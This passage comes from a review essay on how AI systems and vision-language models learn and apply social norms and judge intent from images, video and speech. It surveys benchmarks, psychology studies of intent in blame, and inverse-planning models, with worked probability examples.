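NormPredictor's hints named the right norm in 67.3% of scenes. Its training images were new, but they covered the same 11 tasks as the benchmark, so its training had already included the norms it needed. When NormPredictor received the goal but no image, Gemini 3 Pro's compliance fell from 50.2% to 36.7%. That is still well above the 21.6% without guidance, which suggests that some of the benefit came from having learned which norm usually goes with a task.

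Giving the planners the specific rule barely raised compliance at the road crossing, from 37.3% without guidance to 38.7%. An automated classifier sorted the planners' failures by likely cause. Failure to infer the norm fell from 47.3% of all trials without guidance to 12.5% with the specific rule, but cases where the planner sacrificed either the norm or the goal for the other rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. These figures indicate only a broad trend, because the classifier matched a human reviewer on just 80.8% of a sample, and the reviewer could see the classifier's answers.

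### Do the two diagnoses conflict?

Yerukola and colleagues attribute the models' errors more to judgement, and Zhao and colleagues more to a failure to notice what matters. Their benchmarks use different norms and different tasks. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) helps to separate these differences. The study tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, on 30 short stories about familiar norms such as queueing and not littering. The models answered eight questions about each story, once from a text and once from a four-panel comic strip. Accuracy averaged 95.3% for the texts and 83.6% for the strips.

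The models could evidently judge these norms when they had the facts in words, but they did worse when they had to get the facts from pictures. A few strips were ambiguous, and praise was hard to draw. But outside evaluators agreed with the researchers' answers about 96% of the time on the strips they checked, so unclear drawings probably explain only a small part of the drop.

The three studies' scores measure different things, so the useful comparison in this table is between the last two rows of each column.

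| | Yerukola and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Chowdhury and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms | Customs of particular countries | Familiar everyday rules | Familiar everyday rules |
| Task | Give a verdict | Make a plan | Answer questions |
| Does the prompt raise the subject of norms? | Yes | Not without guidance | Yes |
| Score from images | 25.3% (best model) | 21.6% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 83.6% (average) |
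| Score with a text description | 45.3% (best model, no image) | 67.1% (Gemini 3 Pro, with image) | 95.3% (average, no image) |

A description removes much of the difficulty when the norms are familiar, but more than half of the pairs remain wrong when the norms are local customs. This is expected if each diagnosis is correct for its own material. A model that has learned how queues work mainly has to detect the queue, but one that has never learned what four fish mean in Japan can count them correctly and still give the wrong verdict.

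The form of the task matters too. Yerukola and colleagues ask directly whether behaviour is socially acceptable, so a model cannot fail by not considering norms. Planners often do fail this way. Reminders as vague as "follow traffic rules" raised average compliance from 24.7% to 43.9% without adding any facts about the scene, so part of the planners' failure was not due to misperceiving the scene or not knowing the rule. The planners also received a list of the visible objects, which makes it less likely that they had failed to recognise them, although an object's state or owner could still be unclear.

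The two diagnoses would conflict only if they differed for the same norms and the same task, and neither study tests this. A direct comparison would show a model one set of scenes involving both familiar and local norms, then ask for a verdict in some trials and a plan in others. If the model gave correct verdicts but made plans that broke the same norms, it would be failing to apply what it knew. If its verdicts were wrong even when it had an accurate description of the scene, it would lack the knowledge or the judgement.

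Neither study covers the stronger models released since then, so the scores may understate what current models can do. Both benchmarks also use norms that could have appeared in a model's training data. A newcomer to an unfamiliar group faces both problems at once, because nobody reminds it that a norm applies and it has to learn from the group which details matter.

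## How much of a person's intent can be seen?

A false statement can be a lie or an honest mistake, and a collision in a corridor can be an assault or an accident. Young and Saxe (2011) give the example of a hunter who shoots his hunting partner. If he was aiming at a bird, people generally forgive him and any legal penalty is minimal, but if he was aiming at his partner, both ordinary people and the law hold that he deserves punishment.

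Intent is harder to observe than order, omission or setting, because even a complete history of someone's behaviour may not reveal it. Two people can behave identically up to and including a collision, although only one of them meant to collide. If a group punishes only deliberate collisions, a learner cannot identify that norm from recordings of behaviour, however long they are. The learner can only estimate intent from cues such as a glance or an apology.

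### The intent behind a sanction

A learner may also have to work out what someone meant by a reaction, since a honk may be only a warning. Vinitsky and colleagues say that the situation usually makes the meaning obvious, and that a driver who fears being misunderstood can add a rude gesture. They also point out that a driver may feel punished by a honk meant only as a warning. Honking can therefore change how people drive even when it isn't meant as a sanction.

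A learner still needs to distinguish a honk meant as a warning from one meant as disapproval. A driver who is warned about a child near the road may have broken no norm, in which case a learner that counts the honk as disapproval will record a violation that never happened. The CNM avoids part of this problem because its designers specify which events are sanctions and all the agents know which ones they are. A robot in traffic would have to judge the intent of both the driver who may have done something wrong and the driver who honked.

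### How much weight people give to intent

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) measured how much people's judgements depend on intent and how much on results. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Its versions vary three facts independently: whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the welding will burn it, and whether it does. The study used eight such situations, each with eight versions. Each participant read one version of each situation and answered a single question about it on a seven-point scale, and 160 people answered each question. The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each fact explained.

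| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the person deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Intent matters most in all four judgements, but the outcome explains about seven times as much of the variation in blame and punishment as in wrongness. This is a problem for a learner that relies on sanctions, because sanctions depend partly on luck. Cushman describes two men who drive home drunk and lose control on an icy road. In Massachusetts, the one who hits a tree can expect a $250 fine, while the one who hits a girl faces at least two and a half years in prison. A learner that sees only the penalties could conclude that the rule is mainly about hitting people rather than driving drunk.

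Punishment can depend on events that the offender did not cause. In a later experiment, Cushman changed the versions in which nobody was hurt, so that Jenny's partner still let go of the metal in time but then picked up a different piece of hot metal and was burned. When the victim of a failed attempt to cause harm was hurt in some other way, people assigned less blame and punishment than when nobody was hurt, but their judgements of wrongness showed no such pattern.

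Unlike an observer, Cushman's participants could read in the stories what Jenny wanted and believed. In *Mental states*, a review of research on intent in moral judgement, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) note that most experiments use similarly simple material, while real cues are often subtle. They suggest that intent may therefore count for less outside the laboratory. People who are distracted or under time pressure also judge accidents more harshly. In one study in the review, participants attributed more intent to wrongdoers from a rival political party or another racial group, although the information about them was identical. A learner trained on sanctions from such people would pick up the same bias.

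Groups also punish carelessness, which is often easier to see than malice. Kupfer and colleagues point out that observers can infer how careful someone was from visible precautions and how foreseeable the harm was. For example, video can show that a cyclist who hit a pedestrian at night had no lights on, even though it may not show whether the cyclist meant to do it.

### Does the group's norm depend on intent?

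A newcomer also has to find out whether the group cares about intent. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) reports a study of 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, in rural Ukraine. Participants heard stories in which a person struck someone, poisoned a well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. Some versions described the act as deliberate or accidental. Others instead gave the person a reason to do it or a reason not to. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

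Barrett and colleagues combined the deliberate acts with those that had a motive, and compared them with the rest. Overall, the odds of a judgement one point harsher on a five-point scale were about five times as high for acts with intent. The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for the food taboo, a difference that could have been due to chance (p = 0.055). Intent had the largest effects in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and no significant overall effect among the Himba or on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

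Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* that how much people care about intent depends on the type of violation as well as the society. A learner that estimated only one number for each society would therefore miss much of the variation. In the 2016 data, the effect of intent varied about as much between types of violation as between societies. Even on Yasawa, people excused a man who struck someone in self-defence, or because the other person was blocking the way to a fire. Barrett and Saxe also describe research in Madagascar, where people believe that incest brings disaster whether or not the couple knew they were related, but distinguish accidents from deliberate harm when somebody breaks a neighbour's bucket. Americans ignore intent when they judge whether someone broke a speed limit.

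A learner therefore has to work out separately for each rule how much intent matters, and shouldn't assume in advance that it is irrelevant to food and sex taboos. Young and Saxe found that innocent intent excuses violations of purity less than it excuses harm. *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains* describes one of their comparisons, in which people judged it worse to unknowingly commit incest with a long-lost sibling than to accidentally poison a cousin who had an undisclosed peanut allergy. But Kupfer and colleagues report that in newer studies, which made intent equally clear for disgusting and harmful acts, it mattered equally for both.

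It is easier to judge from video whether someone broke a rule if the rule ignores intent. Such rules impose what lawyers call strict liability. Kupfer and colleagues note that one justification for strict liability in traffic and building rules is the cost of gathering evidence about what people were thinking. The fines for these offences are low, so an occasional unfair penalty does limited damage.

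### Inferring goals from actions

When intent does matter, an observer can try to work backwards from what a person did. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe this as running a model of planning in reverse. The observer calculates what an agent would probably do if it had each of several goals, then applies Bayes' rule:

*P*(goal | actions, environment) ∝ *P*(actions | goal, environment) × *P*(goal | environment)

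The last term is the probability of the goal before the agent acts. The middle term comes from a planner that usually takes the most efficient route to its goal but sometimes makes mistakes. The parameter β controls how reliably the planner chooses the best action.

In a study by Baker and colleagues, 16 people watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went around the wall, viewers thought goal B less likely, because the dot could have reached B more quickly through the gap. The researchers' model made the same inference. The version that best matched people's ratings assumed that agents occasionally change their goals. It did better than a rule based only on the dot's latest move, so the earlier part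 of the path evidently affected people's judgments.

How much a detour reveals depends on β. Suppose the route around the wall is two units longer than the route through the gap for a dot heading for B, and two units shorter for a dot heading for A. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, a dot that goes around has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(2β)) of heading for B. This is about 2% for a reliable planner with β = 2 and 27% for an erratic one with β = 0.5.

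Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, extended inverse planning to social goals, such as helping or hindering another agent, which is closer to what a norm learner needs. But the maze model leaves out false beliefs, a common source of accidents, because Baker and colleagues assume that the agent sees its whole environment. A person who takes the wrong coat has planned sensibly on the basis of a mistake, and an observer who assumes that everyone's beliefs are true would conclude that they wanted someone else's coat. Baker and colleagues outline a fuller model that includes beliefs but do not implement it.

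### Can behaviour separate goals from errors?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise the more basic objection that behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*). For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function.

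A man who often bumps into people may dislike doing so and be clumsy, or enjoy it and be skilful. In general, if a reward function (what a person wants) and a planner (how the person pursues it) fit somebody's behaviour, so do their opposites, which describe a person who wants the reverse and is exactly as bad at getting it as the original person is good. Watching for longer would not help, because this is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

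Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out such absurd ones, given a reasonable programming language in which to measure simplicity. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the original, since it adds only two minus signs to the program. Another of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and just behaves that way. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that the sensible explanation is more complex than these because it has to specify all of a person's biases.

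One reply is that people constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. A learner with similar assumptions has fewer explanations to choose from for what it sees. If it assumes that people rarely want to fall, for example, it can treat most falls as accidents.

But the assumptions have to be roughly right. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), every method that infers goals from behaviour needs a model of how the two are related, and real human data differ measurably from data generated by the standard models. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people repeat certain mistakes, and that an observer who treats all mistakes as random noise will take a repeated mistake for a preference.

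*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how behaviour relates to goals from examples where the goals are known, without assuming that people pursue their goals efficiently. Under standard assumptions, the inferences approach the best possible ones as the number of examples grows, but only if people behave the same way in the training examples as they do when the system is used. To apply this to accidents, a designer would need many examples in which the person's intent is known.

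Predicting how a group will judge an act is also easier than finding out what the person really wanted, and a norm learner only needs to do the first. The group can't observe intent directly either. Its members infer it using shared assumptions, and their sanctions provide some evidence of what those assumptions are. If they regularly mistake clumsiness for malice, a learner that makes the same mistake will predict their sanctions correctly.

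### Evidence before and after a bump

Suppose that one bump in ten in a crowded corridor is deliberate. The person glances at the victim before 60% of deliberate bumps and 20% of accidental ones. A glance therefore raises the probability that a bump was deliberate from 10% to 25%:

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

Suppose also that 80% of deliberate bumpers do not apologise, compared with 20% of accidental ones. If the two cues are independent given the intent, silence after a glance raises the probability that the bump was deliberate further, to 57%. The table shows all the combinations for 1,000 bumps.

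| What an observer sees | Deliberate | Accidental | Share deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance, then silence | 48 | 36 | 57% |
| No glance, then silence | 32 | 144 | 18% |
| Glance, then apology | 12 | 144 | 8% |
| No glance, then apology | 8 | 576 | 1% |

Much of the useful evidence about whether a bump was deliberate comes after it happens. A learner that sees only the moments up to contact can use only the glance, and flagging everyone who glanced gives it a balanced accuracy of 70%. If it also sees the next few seconds, it can reach 80% by flagging everyone who stays silent. Plain accuracy hardly improves. The lowest possible error rate falls only from 10% to 8.8%, because deliberate bumps are rare and nearly half of the people who glance and then stay silent are innocent.

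The 57% would be too high if the cues overlapped. Some people may be both more likely to look at others and less likely to apologise, whatever their intent, and silence would then add less evidence to the glance. Apologies can also be insincere, especially if everyone knows that staying silent makes a person look guilty. Barrett and Saxe describe the Ku Waru people of Papua New Guinea, who remind one another in legal disputes to doubt what people say about their own motives.

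Silence causes another difficulty, since a group may have a separate norm that people must apologise after any bump. A learner who sees the group scold some silent bumpers must work out whether it is punishing deliberate bumps or missing apologies. If the group punishes every violation, the two norms are easy to tell apart, because it will scold about 31% of silent bumpers under the first norm and all of them under the second. They are much harder to tell apart if the group lets most violations pass.

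### What models can infer from video

Early work on intent in video concentrated on mishaps. *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (2019) introduced a dataset of 20,338 clips, more than 50 hours of footage, from YouTube compilations of people's failures. It set three tasks for models: classifying an action as intentional or not, finding the moment when things go wrong, and predicting that moment before it happens. As *Tragedy Plus Time* (2022) explains, paid annotators marked when each video turned from a goal-directed action to an unintentional one. That project left out videos in which the change came in the first or last 1%, because too little footage remained on one side of it to understand what the person was doing.

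When a person falls off a skateboard, the fall plainly shows that they failed at something. An assault is harder to recognise by looking for visible failure, because the attacker's plan succeeds and nothing appears to go wrong. A model could therefore do well on clips of falls by detecting loss of control, and still be unable to tell a shove from a stumble.

Newer work on intention often focuses on what a person is trying to do. *IntentVLM* (2026) describes a system for robots that takes first-person video and describes the observed person's intention in words. One vision-language model is trained to propose possible intentions and another to give the true one, an approach that resembles inverse planning. The system was more accurate than general video models. But knowing that someone is reaching for a coat does not show whether they believe it is theirs.

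*Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025) showed models only moving dots that traced a person's body, and asked them to name the action and the intention behind it. Across actions, accuracy on the two questions was strongly related, both for single people and for pairs. This is consistent with models inferring the intention mainly from their guess about the action. That approach would fail to distinguish deliberate bumps from accidental ones, because the action is the same.

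Models also seem to depend on obvious cues when interpreting accidents. *iSafetyBench* (2025) tested eight vision-language models on videos of industrial work. Accuracy was 55% to 65% for the category that includes security incidents and intentional misconduct, but below 30% for the one that includes rescues and human error. *iSafetyBench* attributes the difference to how visually distinctive the events are. The models only had to name what was happening, so the higher score doesn't show that they recognise bad intent. *AccidentBench* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o had trouble with goal-directed interactions, such as one aircraft passing another, but also with counting moving objects and judging their positions. Some apparent failures to understand a goal may therefore have been failures to follow the movement.

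More recent models still miss what a scene only implies. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) analysed 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models on 522 tasks that require intuitive visual reasoning. In video, 57% of the failures came from missing or misreading something implied, and the most common cause, at 28%, was overlooking the decisive cue. These percentages are shares of the errors, not error rates, and another model, Claude Opus 5, assigned the causes. The tasks did not specifically test intent, but a glance before a bump is the same kind of evidence because it is brief and easy to overlook.

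## How much do video and speech add?

A video clip can show which car reached a junction first, and a soundtrack can reveal whether somebody apologised after a bump. This extra information could let a learner identify norms that a single frame leaves undecided, but only if the recording includes the deciding event and the learner uses it.

### A clip before each sanction

Vinitsky and colleagues proposed extending the CNM by giving its classifier a short stretch of video from before each sanctioning event. Their definitions already allow this. When agent *i* has an opportunity to punish agent *j* at step *t*, the input window can be as long as:

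*C* = (everything *i* observed from step 0 to *t*, everything *i* did from step 0 to *t* − 1)

The experiments used only the observation at step *t*, because the agents' colours already showed their recent work. A clip would restore some of the earlier frames. But even the longest window contains only what agent *i* saw and did, so a longer clip will not show a theft that happened outside its view.

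The classifier's first layer would need to accept several frames. The simplest method is to stack them, so that a 30-frame clip becomes one image with 30 times as many colour channels. But a stacked network has separate weights for each position in the clip, so it may learn to recognise a theft two steps before a sanction and miss the same theft ten steps before. A recurrent network, like the one in the agents' policies, would process the frames one at a time and apply the same weights to each.

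The data would have to change too. Each training update uses 1,056 sanctioning opportunities with one frame each, so switching to 30-frame clips would raise the total to 31,680 frames. Vinitsky and colleagues cut the agents' experience into segments of 100 steps, so opportunities in the first 29 steps of a segment would have incomplete clips unless the program also kept frames from the previous segment. Each update would still include 32 punishments, but each punishment would come with many more events that might explain it, making its cause harder to identify.

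Nobody appears to have published a CNM that learns from clips. A fair test would remove the colour changes, because with them a group could settle on a norm about colours and the classifier would never need the earlier frames. Without the colour changes, a one-frame classifier should struggle to predict punishments for past work, and any benefit of the clip would be easy to measure.

### How long must the clip be?

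In the earlier example of an all-way stop, 25 of 100 crossings were out of turn, and a classifier with one frame had a balanced accuracy of 50%. A clip shows which of the two cars came first if it shows at least one of them arriving, because a car that is already waiting must have come before the other. Suppose both cars arrived before the clip began in 40% of both lawful and unlawful crossings. The lawful and unlawful cases among those 40 crossings still look alike, so the classifier has to guess.

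| Guess in the 40 undecided crossings | Violations recognised (of 25) | Lawful crossings recognised (of 75) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "lawful" | 15 | 75 | 90% | 80% |
| Toss a coin | 20 | 60 | 80% | 80% |
| Always "out of turn" | 25 | 45 | 70% | 80% |

Balanced accuracy is 80% in each case, because the classifier is always right on 60% of crossings and at chance on the other 40% (0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50%). If a share *m* of crossings remains undecided, balanced accuracy is 1 − *m*/2, so reaching 95% requires a clip long enough to decide 90% of crossings.

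The lamp that was right 90% of the time gave a balanced accuracy of 90% from a single frame, which is higher than this clip's. A classifier that used the clip where it could and the lamp elsewhere would reach 96%. Visible traces of past events are therefore still useful to a learner that has video.

A longer video cannot show what happened outside the camera's view. A worn camera has a narrow view, and *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026) describes how objects leave the picture and return as the wearer's attention shifts. Whether an action is acceptable may also depend on an agreement made elsewhere. If a woman phones her neighbour and gets permission to borrow his bicycle, a week of video from the bicycle rack will not distinguish her from a thief. A recording of the call would, but no recording shows what she would have done if he had refused, or whether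 she meant to return the bicycle.

### Judging what to do next in first-person video

Most of the evidence about real video comes from tests of vision-language models. The models may have already learned the norms they are tested on, so the tests measure how well they apply norms to video, not how well they learn norms from sanctions.

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions based on 1,077 clips from Ego4D, a large collection of daily-life video from wearable cameras. After each clip, the model chooses what the wearer should do next from five options, one of which is "none", and then chooses the best justification. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. Keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping, and the best answer is to get to dry ground first.

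The wrong options are plausible because each would be right in a slightly different scene. For a clip of a person walking a dog beside a road, the right action might be to keep the dog on a leash on the pavement. A language model generated other scenes, such as a blind person with a guide dog, and wrote the proper action for each, which became a wrong option for the original clip. Rezaei and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the clip, and two annotators had to agree on the best action. The annotators all lived in the United States, so the answers reflect American norms.

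Models took the test with the questions alone, with a written description of the scene, or with frames from the video. The table gives the percentage of questions on which a model got both the action and the justification right.

| Model | Questions alone | Text description | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2 | 14.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2 | 30.7 | 45.3 |
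| o3-mini | 15.0 | 41.5 | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1 | Not reported | 53.7 |

People scored 92.4%, while always choosing the same option would score 25.3%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%. The video mattered, since Gemini scored less than half as high without any input.

The three models with scores in every column did much better with video than with a written description. Yerukola and colleagues found the opposite for local customs, probably because their descriptions included the detail that decided the answer. Here, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote a description of about 200 words for each clip without knowing the question, so it could easily leave out the detail needed to answer it.

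The results don't establish Rezaei and colleagues' conclusion that language is fundamentally limited in conveying things like spatial relations and visible emotion. A better description might have closed the gap. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored 41.5% from the same descriptions, about the same as Gemini 1.5 Flash scored from the video. Much of the necessary information was evidently in the text, if a model could use it.

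To find out why models failed, Rezaei and colleagues read the written reasoning of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 questions. They attribute over 70% of the errors to faulty reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene. The most common error was misjudging which actions were sensible. Misjudging which of two conflicting norms should take priority accounted for a larger share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors than of GPT-4o's, and an even larger share of people's. But a model's written reasoning does not reliably indicate what it perceived, as the grey-patch test by Park and colleagues showed.

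When Rezaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct actions from the five most similar scenes in the other half of their questions, its score rose from 39.8% to 49.2%. Five randomly chosen examples raised it only to 41.3%. This suggests that examples help mainly when they fit the scene, which may be why retrieved norms hardly helped Zhao and colleagues' planners. Some of the gain may have come from examples taken from the same clip as the question, which could happen because many clips supplied more than one question.

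The "video" in this test was also just a single image without sound. Rezaei and colleagues took one frame per second and arranged the frames in rows of five. A half-second glance can fall between two frames, and spoken remarks are lost.

All the models in the table are several generations old, so their scores from 2024 and early 2025 don't measure what current models can do. Researchers have since turned to harder variants instead of publishing a full set of new scores. *NoRA* (2026), for example, tests whether a model can connect the visible facts in first-person video to its reasons and to possible next actions.

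### What speech contributes

People break and keep many norms by talking. When someone insults another person, apologizes or asks about a salary, the only visible sign may be a moving mouth. *VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a transcript adds to the visuals, using 15-second clips from four American television shows (*Friends*, *The Big Bang Theory*, *The Office* and *Suits*) and four Chinese ones.

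Gemini 2.0 Pro processed each clip with sound, generated a candidate norm for the scene, and labeled whether the characters followed it. Three annotators who had grown up in the relevant country then corrected the entries. They changed 18% to 26% of those for the American shows but 42% to 53% of those for the Chinese ones, so the model's output was much less reliable for the Chinese shows. 273 American and 269 Chinese examples remained after filtering for agreement.

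In the main task, a model is given the norm and must predict whether the characters kept or broke it. Varimalla and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 with different inputs. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for kept and broken norms. The last row is calculated from the share of kept norms in each set.

| Input | American clips | Chinese clips |
|---|---|---|
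| Transcript only | 69.4 | 42.5 |
| Video only | 55.6 | 61.5 |
| Video and transcript | 71.5 | 56.4 |
| Tossing a coin | 49 | 44 |

For the American clips, most of the score came from the transcript. Adding video raised it by only 2.1 points, a gain that Varimalla and colleagues report as statistically significant. For the Chinese clips, the transcript alone did no better than chance. Video alone scored highest, but the drop after adding the transcript was within the margin of error, so it is unclear whether the transcript lowered the score.

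Varimalla and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between the countries, which they call speculative. The software that produced the transcripts may work less well for Chinese, or the cultures may communicate differently. The anthropologist Edward Hall classed the United States as a "low-context" culture, in which people put their meaning into words, and China as a "high-context" one, in which gesture, gaze and posture convey more of it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but repeating it with transcripts corrected by people could. A sharp rise in the Chinese score would show that transcription was the problem.

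The two sets also differ in their mix of norms. Expressing criticism and requesting information account for 58% of the American examples but only 25% of the Chinese ones. Both are acts of speech, so a transcript contains most of the evidence. The American advantage from transcripts could therefore reflect the benchmark's mix of scenes more than how Americans communicate.

In a second task, the model also had to cite evidence for its verdict, and GPT-5 graded the evidence from 1 to 5 by comparing it with what the annotators had written. On the American clips, adding the transcript to the video raised the average grade for verbal evidence from 1.70 to 2.93. Adding video to the transcript raised the grade for gestures and expressions from 1.79 to 2.20. All seven models in the study were worse at citing gestures and expressions than at citing words.

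A transcript also leaves out much of what speech conveys. "Nice work" can be praise or an insult depending on the tone, and a transcript does not distinguish a shout from a whisper. The annotators could hear these differences but InternVL3.5 could not, so the results may understate what sound would add. The results may also overstate how much a robot would gain from speech, because actors on television speak clearly and usually take turns.

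Using more frames or a larger model made little difference. On the American clips, the score was 71.5 with 8 frames per clip, 72.5 with 16 and 71.9 with 32. The 14-billion-parameter version of the model did no better than the 8-billion-parameter version. Yerukola and colleagues likewise found only a weak correlation between a model's size and its score on local customs (r = 0.26).

### Do video models use the order of frames?

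If a model does no better with 32 frames than with 8, it may be treating the clip as a collection of pictures. Researchers have known since 2022 that models can answer many questions in video benchmarks from a single frame, a problem they call single-frame bias. A common test is to shuffle the frames. This changes only their order, so a model that relies on order should do worse.

In several tests, models made little use of the order of a video's frames. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that two versions of the model LLaVA-OneVision kept more than 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks after the frames were shuffled. The proposed reason is that models know how common events usually unfold and can guess the story from isolated frames. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that shuffling had little effect on vision-language models' recognition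 of emotions but lowered the scores of two specialised video models by 15% to 16%. The order therefore contained useful information that the vision-language models did not use.

*What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) compared true and shuffled frame order in 41 cases. In 38, the confidence interval for the advantage of true order included zero. On one set of 105 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 37.1% correctly with the frames in order, 40.0% with them shuffled, and 17.1% with no frames. The model clearly used the frames but gained nothing measurable from their order. But samples of this size could easily miss an advantage of a few percentage points.

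Other experiments did find an effect of frame order. *Moment-Video* (2026) shuffled the frames for 1,000 questions about brief events, which lowered the scores of three models by 7.9, 2.4 and 5.2 percentage points. The models had scored only 18% to 27% with the frames in order, so they kept 71%, 87% and 79% of their accuracy. Shuffling hurt most on questions that involved counting or describing events, and did not lower scores on questions about whether an event was visible. Removing the frames that showed the critical event lowered scores by about twice as much or more, so seeing the event mattered more than seeing it in sequence.

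*Causality Matters* (2025) reports that performance fell significantly when a clip's frames ran backwards. When the frames stayed in order and only their numerical position labels were reversed, the probability of the right answer fell by less than two percent. Reversal may be a more revealing test than shuffling, because a reversed clip of someone entering a room looks like someone leaving it.

*Time Blindness* (2025) used the most extreme material, videos in which the pattern exists only in the changes between frames. Models scored 0%, even after training on 1,100 such videos. Three people scored above 95% at 20 to 30 frames per second, 59.4% at 10, and 0% at one. Sampling can therefore remove information before a model receives it, which matters for the first-person test of Rezaei and colleagues because it also used one frame per second. However, everyday norms rarely depend on such rapid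 changes, and the models tested, including GPT-4o, are no longer recent.

Rezaei and colleagues also tried different input formats with two models. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model chose the right action and, in brackets, the percentage on which it also got the justification right.

| Input | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One joined image, frames in order | 51.9 (45.3) | 46.5 (41.7) |
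| One joined image, frames shuffled | 50.2 (31.9) | 41.2 (24.3) |
| Separate frames, in order | 49.5 (30.5) | 43.5 (27.5) |
| Separate frames, shuffled | 54.9 (35.4) | 45.2 (28.9) |
| Ordinary video file | 48.9 (32.3) | 50.5 (32.0) |

The joined image, with its frames in order, evidently helped the models in some way that order alone does not explain. Shuffling the frames in the joined image sharply lowered the stricter score, but shuffling separate frames slightly raised both scores. An ordinary video file, which keeps the order, did no better on the stricter score than Gemini 1.5 Pro's shuffled frames. Order made little consistent difference to how well the models chose the action.

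A model that scores high on shuffled frames may still be able to use their order, because many questions don't require it. Even some rules about who came first can be applied without knowing the order of the frames. At the all-way stop, one frame of a car waiting at an otherwise empty junction may be enough to show which car came first, wherever that frame appears in the clip.

A model that ignores frame order could not identify or apply the rule that Raha and colleagues' waste-collecting robot must visit the office before the container, however long the clip, because the good and bad sequences contain the same frames in a different order. A benchmark of paired clips with the same frames in different orders and opposite verdicts would directly test whether a model can learn norms about order.

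### Copying the people in view

Another drawback of video of other people is that what is right for them may be wrong for the newcomer. *EGOGAPBENCH* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models confuse what the people in view should do with what somebody standing at the camera's position should do next. It used still photographs instead of video. In one baseball picture, the camera is behind home plate, where the umpire stands. The right answer is to lean forward and judge the pitch, but Qwen3.5 chose to hold the bat ready, which is what the batter in the picture was doing.

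The benchmark has 1,000 questions about 440 photographs. Jung and colleagues chose scenes in which only one person at a time can perform the visible action, so copying it is always a mistake. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 66.1% correctly. A person who tried 200 of the questions scored 94.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% when the right response was to watch or wait, nearly as well as that person, but only 50.9% when it had to take an active part.

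Jung and colleagues also modified the questions from Rezaei and colleagues, replacing one option with something that another person in the scene was doing. The accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model than any in the original study, fell by nearly half. The original scores may therefore overstate the models' ability, since the options rarely included another person's actions.

Training five open models on an existing collection of first-person video lowered their accuracy on the new benchmark by an average of about a third, while their understanding of first-person scenes hardly changed. Jung and colleagues suggest that such videos usually show the wearer's hands, so a model can learn to get the answer from the hands without working out its own position in the scene. Training on similar photographs from the team's own collection improved accuracy, but not to human level.

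Copying others is often a sensible way to learn a norm. A visitor who sees everyone removing their shoes should probably do the same. The benchmark excludes such cases by design, so its scores do not measure how often copying would go wrong in daily life. They do show that a learner needs to link each act it observes to the role of the person doing it. A robot that watches waiters and customers for a month has evidence about two sets of norms, and it will misuse it if it cannot tell which set applies to the robot itself.

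### The privacy cost

Longer clips and sound require more recording of people who have not agreed to it. Cameras in a city would have to run almost continuously to fill the shared database that Vinitsky and colleagues imagine for cars, because another driver is nearly always within earshot. Recording only offenders would not be enough, because the classifier also needs examples of unpunished behaviour.

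With public sanctions, companies don't have to reveal their cars' rewards and policies, but the recordings expose everyone the cars pass. A single frame shows that a person was on a certain street, and a clip with sound may also show who they were with and what they said. Zamani and Ziaeetabar list privacy among the research priorities for first-person video.

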